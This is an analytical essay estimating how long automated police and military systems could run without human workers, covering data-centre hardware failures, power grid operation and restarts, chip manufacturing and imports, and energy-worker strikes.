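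Hardware failures are a better guide than interruptions to how many servers would be lost without technicians. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures required repair by the supplier. Meta's newer figures come to about 5.4% a month if 78% of the interruptions were hardware faults and each affected a different server. The rate of permanent losses is probably lower, because a restart clears some hardware faults and some servers fail repeatedly.

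### If no technician came

Suppose 2% to 5% of the working servers fail each month and nobody repairs them, though software still restarts any that have only frozen.

| Time without repairs | Servers still working if 2% fail a month | Servers still working if 5% fail a month |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 98% | 95% |
| Six months | 89% | 74% |
| One year | 78% | 54% |
| Two years | 62% | 29% |

Servers would therefore outlast the drones and cameras in the earlier examples, only 37% of which would still work after six months without repairs. If the police needed two-fifths of the campus and could switch off everyone else's work, they would have enough servers for one and a half to nearly four years.

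The decline would be less smooth than the table suggests. *AIReSim* (2026) describes hardware failures as following a "bath-tub" curve, with most systematic faults appearing when equipment is either new or old. A small share of servers causes most of those faults. A new campus might lose its worst servers early and then decline more slowly until the rest began to wear out.

These figures cover faults that stop one machine, such as a bad chip, memory module or drive. A failed network switch can cut off every server in a rack, the cabinet that holds them, but this is rare. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of Alibaba's rack switches crash or have a critical error each month. The company also connects each server to two switches so that one failure does not disconnect it.

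Cooling and power faults are more dangerous because they can stop a whole hall, a room containing many racks. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's newer job, but Meta had people to maintain the equipment. Data centres usually have spare pumps and chillers, but these protect the hall only if somebody repairs the first failure before the next one.

In an invented example, a hall needs four of its five cooling pumps, and each pump fails once every five years on average. If technicians repair every failure within a day, two pumps will be out of action together about once in 450 years. If nobody repairs them, there is a 22% chance that at least two will fail within a year. With two pumps out, the hall overheats unless software shuts down enough servers in time. A large leak or a fault in the main electrical equipment could stop the hall at once.

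The ruler's most urgent need would therefore be a small crew to run the cooling and power. Keeping one engineer on duty at all times in each of Abilene's eight buildings would take 39 people. These engineers would have more leverage than the hundreds who replace parts in servers, but the ruler could look for substitutes elsewhere. Crusoe notes that commercial and industrial buildings widely use the same type of cooling, though rarely on this scale. An engineer from an office block could probably service the pumps sooner than a newcomer could learn to repair the high-voltage equipment.

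### Spare servers and robots

An operator could prepare for the absence of technicians by installing extra servers and leaving broken ones in place. At the failure rates in the table, a site would have to start with between 1.6 and 3.4 times as many servers as it used to still have enough after two years. This would save some technicians' wages but add a very high cost for chips, and the extra servers would not help if the cooling stopped. A ruler might still pay for them to survive a strike.

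Robots do some of the manual work in data centres. Microsoft has developed robots that clean and install optical fibres and handle the small plug-in devices that connect them to network equipment. The robots have to reach through dense bundles of delicate cables, which are as hard for a robot to handle as the wiring of a drone. Microsoft aims to create a data centre that maintains itself, from assembling the racks to removing old equipment.

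Most data centre robots are still at an early stage. Companies are testing or starting to adopt them for tasks such as helping to install hardware, monitor servers and manage cables, according to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations*. Security robots are further along. Angelo (2026), in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*, reports that four-legged robots costing $300,000 each were already guarding some of the largest American data centres in March 2026. These robots can take over patrols from human guards, but people are still needed for maintenance work such as replacing pumps.

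## Generating and delivering the electricity

Servers can go months without repairs, but they stop as soon as both the mains and the backup supply fail, and drones stop when their batteries run out. Even so, power workers may not have more leverage than the rest of the support workforce, because most of them do work that a country could go without for weeks, and a ruler could run the most important machines from a separate power system with about twenty staff.

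### From the mine to the socket

Miners and gas-field crews extract fuel, and railways and pipelines carry it to power stations. Plant operators use heat from the fuel to drive a turbine, which turns a generator. Transformers then raise the voltage for long-distance lines, and substations lower it for streets and buildings. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants don't need fuel workers because they use no fuel.

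*Quantifying Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Generating Technologies* (Jenson, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), written for the US Department of Energy, estimates how many staff typical American power plants have. The table converts its figures to one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of capacity. The last column adjusts for the time plants spend idle or below full power. A solar farm, for example, produces on average 23% of what its panels could produce in full sun.

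| Source | On-site staff per GW of capacity | Fuel workers per GW of capacity | On-site staff per GW of average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 544 | 106 | 584 |
| Coal | 143 | 232 | 338 |
| Wind (on land) | 47 | None | 139 |
| Solar | 24 | None | 103 |
| Hydro | 30 | None | 88 |
| Gas | 42 | 222 | 71 |

Of the people a gas plant relies on, five in six work in gas fields and on pipelines, and the plant itself looks almost deserted. The nuclear figure is close to the one in the OECD's *Measuring employment generated by the nuclear power sector*, which gives about 600 staff for a one-gigawatt reactor, after ten years of construction by about 1,200 people.

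The low figures for hydro and solar call for more caution. Jenson and colleagues assume three people at a 100-megawatt dam and count only staff based at the plant, so they leave out a mechanic who visits from a regional workshop. The American Public Power Association puts US generating capacity at nearly 1,400 gigawatts, and the Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) puts employment in utility generation at 192,000 people in 2025. That comes to about 140 people per gigawatt, which is more than one would expect from the mix of plants in the table.

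Overhauls bring in still more people. Specialist crews open large turbines every few years to inspect the blades and replace worn ones. Most reactors shut down every 18 to 24 months for refuelling, and contractors come in for several weeks to do maintenance that requires the reactor to be off.

### How soon anyone would miss them

Control rooms need people every hour of the day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* counts 43,700 control room workers in the United States in 2025, of whom 29,800 ran non-nuclear power plants, 5,200 ran reactors and 8,600 directed the flow of power through the grid. Staffing one post around the clock takes nearly five people, so only about 9,000 of these workers are on shift at any moment.

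American utilities employed 65,310 power-line workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Utilities*. City residents might hardly notice these workers' absence for days in calm weather, but they would notice it within hours after a storm.

| Work | US jobs in 2025 | When customers would probably notice a stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| Control rooms | 43,700 | Within hours or days |
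| Line repair by utilities | 65,310 | Within days or weeks, sooner after a storm |
| Extracting oil, gas, coal and uranium | 405,000 | Days for gas, weeks or months for coal, more than a year for uranium |
| Building power lines, pipelines and storage | 555,000 | After months or years |

The figures in the last two rows come from the Department of Energy and include many people who have little to do with electricity, since most oil goes into vehicles. The times are rough judgements. Fuel workers' leverage depends mainly on how much fuel the plants store. Coal plants usually store enough coal to last for weeks, while most gas plants burn gas as it arrives.

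Training affects the electricity supply over an even longer period, so a ruler could neglect recruitment for years before the supply suffered. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that plant operators and dispatchers typically need several years of on-site experience to become fully competent. A reactor operator's licence is valid at only one plant, which is probably one reason Russia pressed the staff of the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant to stay. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) estimates that sustaining America's existing reactors requires about 4,000 recruits a year. In advanced economies, retirements outnumber new entrants by 1.7 to 1 in nuclear work and 1.4 to 1 in grid work, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in BusinessDay.

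Automation is slowly reducing these numbers. The Bureau expects 4% fewer control-room jobs by 2035, as modern control rooms automate some tasks. It says software could reroute power during an outage, but it still expects people to manage the grid as a whole.

### Why supply must match demand

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. If demand exceeds supply, the difference comes at first out of the motion of the spinning generators, which slow down. The frequency of the current falls with them:

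df/dt = f₀ΔP/(2HS)

In this equation, df/dt is how fast the frequency changes, f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is supply minus demand. S is the combined rating of the spinning generators, and H is the number of seconds for which their motion alone could supply that much power. Suppose a 50-hertz grid has 50 gigawatts of generators with an H of four seconds, and a one-gigawatt plant fails. The frequency falls by 50 × 1/(2 × 4 × 50) = 0.125 hertz a second. With no response, it would reach 49 hertz after eight seconds, which is about where European grids start disconnecting customers automatically.

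Automatic equipment responds during those eight seconds. Governors on the turbines detect the falling speed and let in more steam, gas or water. Relays open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second if a line carries too much current or a generator's voltage leaves its safe range. If the frequency still falls, other relays cut power to whole districts to keep the rest of the grid running. Dispatchers then have a few minutes to bring in reserve plants.

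Equipment that protects itself can also spread a failure. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises an expert inquiry that finished in March 2026. The inquiry found many interacting causes, including oscillations and poor voltage control. Voltage rose quickly, and generators disconnected one after another. Automatic equipment also separated the Iberian grid from the rest of Europe, which kept its power, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

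Operators could do little in a minute and a half. Some gas-fired and other conventional plants responded too late because they relied on manual operations, according to The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout*. Skilled staff make more of a difference beforehand, when they set the protective equipment and decide which plants should run, and afterwards, when they restart the system.

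### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because pumps, fans and valves have to run before the turbine does. After a blackout, engineers begin with the few plants that can start alone, usually hydroelectric dams or small turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines, in a process called a black start. The first plant sends power along a line to a second plant and a small amount of demand. Together these form an island, a small grid that runs separately from the rest.

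Operators then reconnect customers in blocks. If a block is too large, the frequency drops and the island shuts down again. If they energise a long line with too few customers on it, the voltage climbs. Before joining two islands, they have to match frequency, voltage and timing, or the surge can damage generators. Dispatchers can operate many switches remotely, but somebody has to go to the site when communications fail, a breaker doesn't respond or a turbine trips for an unknown reason.

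Spain had eight electrical islands running three hours after the grid collapsed, according to Power Peak Digest. Some of the first black starts had failed, and some lines disconnected repeatedly. Portugal's transmission network was fully restored after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 15 and a half. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* notes that both countries had hydroelectric plants to start from and that connections to France and Morocco also helped. The experts want compulsory black-start tests every three years and after major changes to control equipment, according to Digital Substation. Crews seldom restart a grid for real, and much of their skill is tacit, so they can lose it without anyone noticing.

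### Venezuela in March 2019

On 7 March 2019 most of Venezuela lost power, and some areas waited about a week to get it back. Most of the country's electricity came from one dam, Guri, through a few very high-voltage lines. Several attempts to restart the grid failed in the first days.

The government attributed the failure to an American cyberattack on Guri's control system, and later to electromagnetic attacks as well, but published no evidence that outsiders could check. Venezuelan engineers and union officials blamed a bush fire beneath the main lines, where maintenance crews had let vegetation grow. Suddenly losing those lines would have left the turbines with nowhere to send their power, and they would have shut down to prevent damage. This explanation is better supported because it requires only a common kind of fault on a grid in visibly poor condition.

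Neither account explains why the blackout lasted so long. Engineers said that experienced operators had left Guri over low pay and political pressure, and that their replacements struggled to restart and synchronise the turbines. More than three million Venezuelans had emigrated by then, so such a loss of skill is plausible. But many fuel-burning plants near the cities were also broken or short of fuel, and even an excellent crew would have found it hard to stabilise the grid without them. The government blamed some of its difficulties on American sanctions, which may have made parts harder to buy. But Venezuela had declared an electricity emergency in 2010, nine years before the United States sanctioned its state oil company.

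Staff, spare parts and money all declined at the same time, so nobody can say how many of those days were due to the missing operators. Their departure probably lengthened the blackout without causing it. The blackout did not bring down President Maduro, whose soldiers and police could work without electricity. An automated force would have needed another source of power to recharge.

### Repair crews in Ukraine

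Ukraine shows how much work it takes to keep a grid running under repeated attack. In one week around the start of September 2026, crews from DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, restored power to more than 900,000 homes in 596 settlements, as Mukhina reported in *Now on the 1,657th day* (2026). In November, Russian strikes damaged ten DTEK facilities around Kyiv in a week and cut off power to more than 203,000 families. Repairs took four days, according to Mukhina's *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (2026). The number of restored homes is a poor measure of the size of the workforce, since one repair can reconnect thousands of homes and the same home can lose power twice.

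In *Reporter's notebook*, Culverwell (2026) describes a visit to a bombed DTEK power station where people worked shifts of 12 and sometimes 24 hours, with no days off. A 12-hour shift every day adds up to 84 hours a week, about two and a half times the weekly average for someone who works 1,800 hours a year. Culverwell spent well over an hour of the six-hour visit in a shelter. If workers lose a sixth of each shift this way, they still work about twice the usual hours, and a plant whose staff would not work such hours would need roughly twice as many people.

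Repairs depend on spare parts as much as on working hours. Workers at the plant repaired a transformer earlier in the year, but another strike destroyed it, and they now salvage bolts from broken circuit breakers. A year earlier, Ukraine had struggled to find compatible parts because its equipment differs from that of most European countries. DTEK has since built up stocks, some from Turkey, and its chief executive expects faster repairs this winter.

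Repair work has also become very dangerous. On 2 December 2026 an attack in Kyiv killed three energy workers, and ten more were injured there and in two other regions, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. Two days later the energy minister said that Russia was targeting repair crews (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*). The grid operator had meanwhile extended round-the-clock restrictions to most of the country, cutting power to homes in turn. Ukrainians accept these conditions to keep their country alive, but a ruler at war with part of his own population could hardly expect the same from crews who sympathised with the other side.

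### A separate system for the police

A ruler might avoid depending on the national grid by giving the automated army and police their own solar panels, batteries or gas turbines. Data centres and military bases already have backup generators, so this would require no new technology.

Suppose an automated police force draws a constant 50 megawatts. A million cameras at 10 watts each use 10 megawatts. If one H100 chip can analyse video from 50 cameras, as guessed earlier, the system needs 20,000 chips, which would draw about 20 megawatts with cooling. Ten thousand drones and their docks might average 2 megawatts, which leaves 18 megawatts for radio masts, robots and buildings.

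If solar panels average 23% of their capacity, the figure Jenson and colleagues use, 217 megawatts of panels would average 50 megawatts over a year. Panels that yield 200 watts per square metre in full sun would cover 1.1 square kilometres, and the whole site, including the gaps between rows, would cover perhaps five square kilometres. Supplying 50 megawatts for 14 hours without sun would require 700 megawatt-hours of batteries. At the prices in their study, the panels and batteries would cost about $630 million.

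Cloudy weeks and winter are harder to cover. Three days of storage would take 3,600 megawatt-hours and cost about $1.6 billion, so diesel generators are a more sensible backup. If they supplied a fifth of the year's electricity at a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, they would burn about 22 million litres. Gas turbines could instead supply all the electricity.

| | Solar, batteries and diesel | Gas turbines |
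|---|---|---|
| Main equipment | 217 MW of panels, 700 MWh of batteries, 50 MW of generators | Three 25 MW turbines, one of them spare |
| Site | About 5 square kilometres | A few hectares |
| Fuel a year | 22 million litres of diesel | At least 90 million cubic metres of gas |
| Staff | About 20 | About 15 |

The staff figures include about ten people to fill two posts around the clock, plus five mechanics. The solar farm needs another five people. Jenson and colleagues' ratio would give the gas plant only three employees, too few to keep even one person on duty at all times.

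The total labour would hardly change. The American power industry worked 852.6 million hours in 2025, according to FRED's *Hours Worked for Utilities*, and generated about 4,260 billion kilowatt-hours, according to the EIA's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026). That is 12 minutes of work per megawatt-hour, so supplying a constant 50 megawatts from the grid takes the equivalent of about 50 full-time workers. But that work is spread across hundreds of thousands of people, any of whom might join a strike, whereas the ruler could choose the 20 himself.

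The 20 would still depend on people outside the fence. Refinery workers and tanker drivers supply the diesel, although 27 million litres in tanks would run the whole force for 90 days without sun. The turbines need a steady flow of gas and, every few years, specialists to overhaul them. Factories make the spare circuit boards, breakers and inverters (which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current). Many of those factories are abroad, and the United States imported about 88% of its solar panels in 2022. But factory workers would have little immediate leverage if, as Jenson and colleagues assume, panels last 35 years and batteries last 20.

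Delivering the power is harder than generating it. One fenced site can supply a data centre and a drone base beside it, but the cameras and radio masts are spread across the country. Running private lines to all of them would take nearly as many line workers as the public network. The ruler could instead fit every camera with a small solar panel and a battery. If each battery lasted eight years and took two hours to replace, a million cameras would need about 140 technicians for battery changes, in addition to the roughly 2,300 needed to maintain them at Beihai's ratio.

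A determined ruler could probably keep the drones flying and most of the cameras running through a long strike by public grid workers. But he could not keep the public's phones charged or payment systems working, and the police use both to find people. Drone factories, refineries and waterworks would also stop unless he built power plants for them, and each plant would need its own operators, fuel and power lines.

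## Making the chips and other imported parts

Hardly any country can make all the chips in its drones, cameras and servers, so even a ruler who builds his own power stations usually has to buy chips from abroad. For most rulers, foreign workers at foreign companies make them. His police have no power over these workers, but the workers also have little reason to strike over how he treats his citizens. Their employers and governments decide whether he gets the chips.

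### Cheap chips and advanced ones

A small drone steers with a microcontroller, a simple computer on a single chip that typically costs a few dollars. Many drones use one from STMicroelectronics, a European company, and Chinese firms such as GigaDevice sell close substitutes. The chips that manage a drone's power supply can be even simpler to make. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, also offers power-control chips made with a 180-nanometre process, while one of its advanced processes is called 3 nanometres. These labels name generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.

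Dozens of companies can make mature chips, so a drone maker that can no longer get its usual microcontroller can usually find another supplier. It may have to redesign a circuit board and adapt the software, which could delay production for weeks or months.

AI data centres need accelerators, large chips such as Nvidia's H100 that do many calculations at once. TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones. The small AI chips that let a drone recognise a target without a data link are less advanced. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia module with such a chip in the V2U, a new Russian attack drone. Samsung makes that chip with a process several years behind TSMC's best.

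### From a design to a finished accelerator

Making an accelerator takes five main stages, and a handful of companies dominate each.

| Stage | The work | Companies that are hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software | Nvidia and a few rivals; Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens for the software |
| Wafers | Factories grow crystals of very pure silicon and slice them into discs | Shin-Etsu and Sumco in Japan, and three smaller firms |
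| Lithography | A machine projects the pattern of one layer onto the wafer | ASML in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany |
| Processing | Other machines etch the pattern and add or remove material, layer after layer | TSMC, Samsung and Intel; Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for the machines |
| Packaging | Workers and machines cut up the wafer and mount each chip beside stacks of memory | TSMC; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the memory |

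Lithography is the step in chipmaking with the fewest suppliers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells lithography machines that use it. The machines produce the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser.

TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025 and Intel had 85,100, according to 3DTested. ASML had the equivalent of more than 44,000 full-time staff, according to its *Strategic report*. It sold 535 machines that year, or one for about every 80 staff, although many were simpler than its EUV models. In early 2026, ASML proposed cutting about 1,700 jobs, mainly leadership roles, while continuing to expand manufacturing and customer support (Evertiq, 2026).

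ASML also buys from 5,100 suppliers, some of which it cannot easily replace. According to longform.social, it had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion for expansion by the end of 2025 because Zeiss is its only source for the optics. A few hundred mirror-makers in southern Germany could therefore delay new chip factories on three continents, though existing factories would keep running.

### Why automated factories employ so many people

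A modern chip factory, or fab, has few people on its production floor. Vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers from machine to machine, and software decides which wafer goes where. TSMC also uses AI to detect failing equipment and inspect wafers for defects. Even so, about half of TSMC's employees are what it calls professionals, mostly engineers, and another 24,917 are technicians.

The engineers are there mainly because small errors accumulate. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and a fault in any of them can ruin a chip. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the share of working chips, or yield, is pⁿ. With 500 steps, the yield is under 1% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, 61% at 99.9%, and 95% at 99.99%.

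Chipmaking machines lose precision as residue builds up on the walls of an etching chamber, a light source weakens, or a new batch of chemicals differs slightly from the last. Engineers have to work out which of hundreds of steps caused a drop in yield and adjust the settings, often without disturbing the other products on the same line. TSMC made 12,682 different products in 2025.

A large fab has about 2,000 machines, which technicians clean and repair. If each machine needed two technicians for ten hours a week, which is a guess, the fab would need about 1,150 technicians. Specialists from ASML and other equipment makers do some of the hardest repairs, so a fab also depends on people its owner doesn't employ.

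### If the staff disappeared

Much of this work requires tacit knowledge. In his debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details that a textbook would not contain, such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine.

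In a piece with Lee, Cotra gives two reasons why AI might get around this. Companies could train AI systems on the work while the experts are still there, since automating it would be profitable. Or AI systems might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, experiment, do the job badly at first and improve quickly.

Companies have begun to do some of what the first reply requires. TSMC's staff registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, so a great deal of their knowledge is now in writing. The company has also started combining generative AI with its engineers' expertise to find the causes of production problems. But TSMC bases its training policy on the assumption that 70% of learning comes from experience and only 10% from formal courses. An AI would also have to learn from the experts before they left. TSMC would own the result, so a ruler elsewhere could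 use it only if TSMC sold it to him or his spies stole it.

A wafer typically spends about three months in an advanced fab, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips would get about four rounds of experimental results a year. It could learn faster by testing steps separately and trying many settings at once, but it would still need people or capable robots to repair the machines.

Lee's scenario is also far harsher than any strike. If the staff of one fab walked out, people at other fabs and at the equipment makers would still know most of what the replacements needed to learn. An estimate of decades is plausible only if nearly all the experts are gone or refuse to help.

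### Moving the work to Arizona

TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, shows how long the transfer takes when the experts do help. TSMC announced the plant in 2020 and first sent Americans to Taiwan. GPEC's *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees* describes nearly 100 employees and family members arriving in Tainan for 12 to 18 months of training. In July 2023 the company postponed production to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers, according to Fortune (2023). It also brought in about 500 Taiwanese workers to speed up construction. 9to5Mac reported that about half of the plant's 2,200 employees still came from Taiwan at the end of 2024.

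In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that the yield in Phoenix was 4% better than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan*. TSMC had always kept its most efficient plants in Taiwan (Fortune, 2024). By July 2026 the first Arizona fab was contributing to profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). It supplies Apple alone with about 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

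The move took more than four years from the announcement to a competitive yield, with hundreds of experienced people on site. This suggests that the work can be done outside Taiwan, but gives little indication of how long it would take without the Taiwanese. The Arizona staff also have to keep learning. Wccftech reports that TSMC sent Arizona engineers back to Taiwan to learn its 3 and 2 nanometre processes. Production at the second fab, which will use the 3 nanometre process, is not due until the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

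Newcomers can learn some of the jobs much faster. *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms* (Yu, 2026) describes a free 12-week course near Phoenix that includes about 20 hours in a clean room. Its students include a schoolteacher and a business graduate, and it prepares them for interviews as entry-level technicians. Such technicians would have far less leverage than the engineers who know why a plant's yield has fallen.

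The American chip industry could be short as many as 157,000 workers by 2030, according to a trade-group official quoted by Yu. TSMC and its South Korean rivals are still flying in hundreds of experienced staff to run American plants and train local workers. A government that wanted its own fabs would therefore need such staff from abroad, and Taiwan could make it hard for its workers to leave the country.

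### Foreign parts in the Geran

Drones need far less advanced parts, but their makers import many of them. CNN reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian intelligence had removed 52 components from a Shahed that Ukrainian forces brought down in 2022, and had attributed 40 of them to American companies. Many were ordinary chips that distributors sell for cars and household electronics. Russia still relies on foreign parts for its own version, the Geran. *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles* (Zoria, 2026) describes the expanding Alabuga plant as using Chinese parts.

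Western governments banned the sale of such components to Russia, but the trade continued through intermediaries. A smuggler can carry thousands of microcontrollers in a suitcase, and the manufacturer often doesn't know who the final buyer is. The workers who made the chips couldn't have stopped these sales by refusing to supply Russia, because they couldn't tell which chips would end up there.

Besides chips, the imported parts of a small drone include motor magnets, battery cells and a camera. China makes about 90% of the world's strong rare-earth magnets and most of its lithium-ion cells. Both Russia and Ukraine build drones with Chinese parts, so the Chinese government could slow both sides' production at once. It has restricted exports of some drone parts since 2023 without cutting off either country completely.

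Unlike Alabuga's assemblers and engineers, Chinese factory workers don't live under Russian rule, and China's government might sell parts to a ruler no matter how badly he treated his people.

### Controls on advanced chips

Governments can control accelerators more easily than microcontrollers, because accelerators are expensive, few companies make them and buyers install them by the thousand. The United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since 2022. Chinese companies could partly get around this by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported that month that Moonshot, a leading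 Chinese AI company, expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to rented chips abroad.

China has nevertheless made progress without the newest machines. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine there. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced a 7 nanometre processor for a Huawei phone by using older lithography machines and exposing some layers several times. The repeated exposures take more machine time and increase the risk of faults, but a police force could probably manage with slower and more expensive chips.

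Copying the machines also depends on skilled people. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. A ruler who can't import these machines may therefore be able to gain some of the knowledge needed to build them, if he can recruit the few dozen people who have it.

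Export controls also depend on what the supplying government wants. American officials designed these controls to hold back China as a rival, not to protect Chinese citizens from their police. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best accelerators each to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies with few political freedoms. A supplying government would probably keep selling chips to a friendly autocrat, but it could cut off an unfriendly one even if his own people supported him.

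### How soon a cut-off would hurt

A ruler who rents computing abroad could lose access as soon as the foreign government orders it cut off. If he owns the chips, nobody abroad can easily take them away, and he can use them until they fail.

During Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3, problems with the accelerators, including their memory, caused about 59% of the unexpected interruptions. If each of these problems had destroyed a different chip, Meta would have lost about 1.5% of its chips during the run, or 10% a year. The true failure rate is probably lower, since some faults disappear after a restart. The table assumes that technicians are still at work and can get everything except new accelerators.

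| Time since the last import | Chips still working if 5% fail a year | Chips still working if 10% fail a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 95% | 90% |
| Five years | 77% | 59% |
| Ten years | 60% | 35% |

At the higher rate, a campus the size of Abilene would take nearly nine years to fall to two-fifths of its capacity, the amount that 20 million cameras need. Chips may start to fail faster as they age, and nobody has yet run a large number of modern accelerators for that long. But the second-hand chips in *DumpsterCluster* were still running a large language model long after data centres had stopped buying chips of that type.

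An army would be affected earlier, because its enemies would be buying better chips while its own stayed the same. It would run short of drones even sooner. Zoria's article mentions a Russian reserve of 6,000 drones, which is about 17 days of production at the rate of 355 a day that Russia planned for August 2026. Factories would also have some parts in stock, but a complete halt in imports would probably reduce the number of attacks within weeks or a few months.

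Police drones last longer. A force with 10,000 drones that each last four years would still have half of them two years after it lost access to parts for new ones. A ban on chip exports would therefore give a ruler who only polices an unarmed population years to find a smuggler, reach an agreement with the foreign government or draw on a stockpile.

### Would chips hold back a rapid expansion?

Binder's estimate that a fully automated economy could double every year assumes that chip production can keep up. A commenter on his first post suggested that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips might be the main obstacle, but doubted that this would prevent very fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the physical capital such an economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip industry. He said he had not studied the question in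 detail and that his tables might obscure the problem by including chipmaking in a larger industry.

The reader was not convinced, and thought everything depends on whether huge spending can speed up the growth of such a complicated industry. The shortage, in their view, might come at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another commenter said that EUV lithography, used for the most advanced chips, might be hard to expand quickly, but that producing many more chips by older methods should be quite feasible.

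Lee doubts that replacing a fab's workers with machines would speed up production much, since most routine tasks are probably automated already. Cotra replies that the greater benefit would be building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees but suspects that the hard part of building more fabs is passing on what the Taiwanese experts know.

TSMC's recent growth supports Lee on this. Its workforce grew by 8% in 2025, and at that rate it would take nine years to double. The company had 24 fabs under construction and had already sent out almost every team it could spare from Taiwan, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. Headcount understates the growth in output, though, since revenue rose by 32% that year, partly because of higher prices. Binder's model starts after AI and robots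 can do all the work, so it leaves out the earlier years, when a shortage of experienced engineers would matter.

A ruler who wants a police force of fixed size needs much less. The 400,000 accelerators for 20 million cameras would take about 13,000 wafers, if each wafer yields 30 good chips. If each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures, also a guess, one of ASML's current machines could do all of them in about 36 days at its rate of 230 wafers an hour. The order would be a very small part of TSMC's output, but filling it would still require the whole fab, the machine makers and their suppliers.

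## Strikes by oil, rail and power workers

Workers in a ruler's own oilfields, railways and power stations sometimes have reason to stop work over how he treats his people, while foreign chipmakers have little. Strikes by these workers have helped to end a monarchy, win a constitution and bring down a regional government. Other strikes in the same industries failed, mostly where the government could find substitutes, arrest the organisers and rely on other income.

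### How a few workers can stop a state

When workers strike, the harm done by each day of shortage depends on how many other activities need what they produce. People can eat rice if a city's bakers strike, but a strike by its power workers stops the bakeries too, along with water pumps, petrol pumps and cash machines. The length of the shortage depends on stocks and on how long each side can keep going.

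Let S be the number of days that stocks last once production stops. Let E be the number of days the strikers can hold out before hunger, threats or arrests send them back to work, and let R be the number of days the ruler needs to restore supply with other people. The shortage ends at E or R, whichever comes first, so its length in days is:

min(E, R) − S

A negative result means there is no shortage. Suppose refinery workers can go 60 days without pay, the country has petrol for 20 days, and the ruler needs 90 days to train substitutes. Drivers go without petrol for 40 days. If retired staff can restart the refinery after 30 days, the shortage lasts only 10 days. If the country had stored 60 days of petrol, there would be no shortage. The formula applies to strikes that stop all output. If a strike only halves output, the stocks last twice as long.

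For electricity, S is close to zero because grids store almost none of it. A government that depends on oil exports has a stock of domestic fuel that may last for weeks and a stock of foreign currency that may last for months.

### Why coal gave workers more power than oil

Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon democracy* (2009) is the best-known account of which energy workers can stop a state. Mitchell argues that coal helped create mass democracy in Europe and North America because of how it was transported. A few coalfields supplied whole countries through a few railways, canals and ports, and many workers had to gather at the junctions. A stoppage at one junction could cut off distant factories and cities. Miners also worked in pairs at the coalface, where supervisors seldom saw them, and they fought to keep that independence. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three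 times as often as workers in major industries did on average.

By the early twentieth century, strikes were spreading from mines to railways and docks. Mitchell thinks this threat helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept universal suffrage and the welfare state. A wave of German coal strikes in 1889, for example, led Kaiser Wilhelm II to abandon Bismarck's hard line and support labour reforms.

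Oil needs fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, because underground pressure drives it to the surface. Those workers stay above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace the railwaymen, and oil-fired ships need no stokers. Coal had to pass through a single main channel, but oil is easy to ship across oceans and can often go around a blockage. A company that loses one field to a strike can redirect its tankers to another. Mitchell reports that American officials sent scarce steel and Marshall Plan money to Middle Eastern oil projects, and justified this partly by the need to weaken Europe's coal miners.

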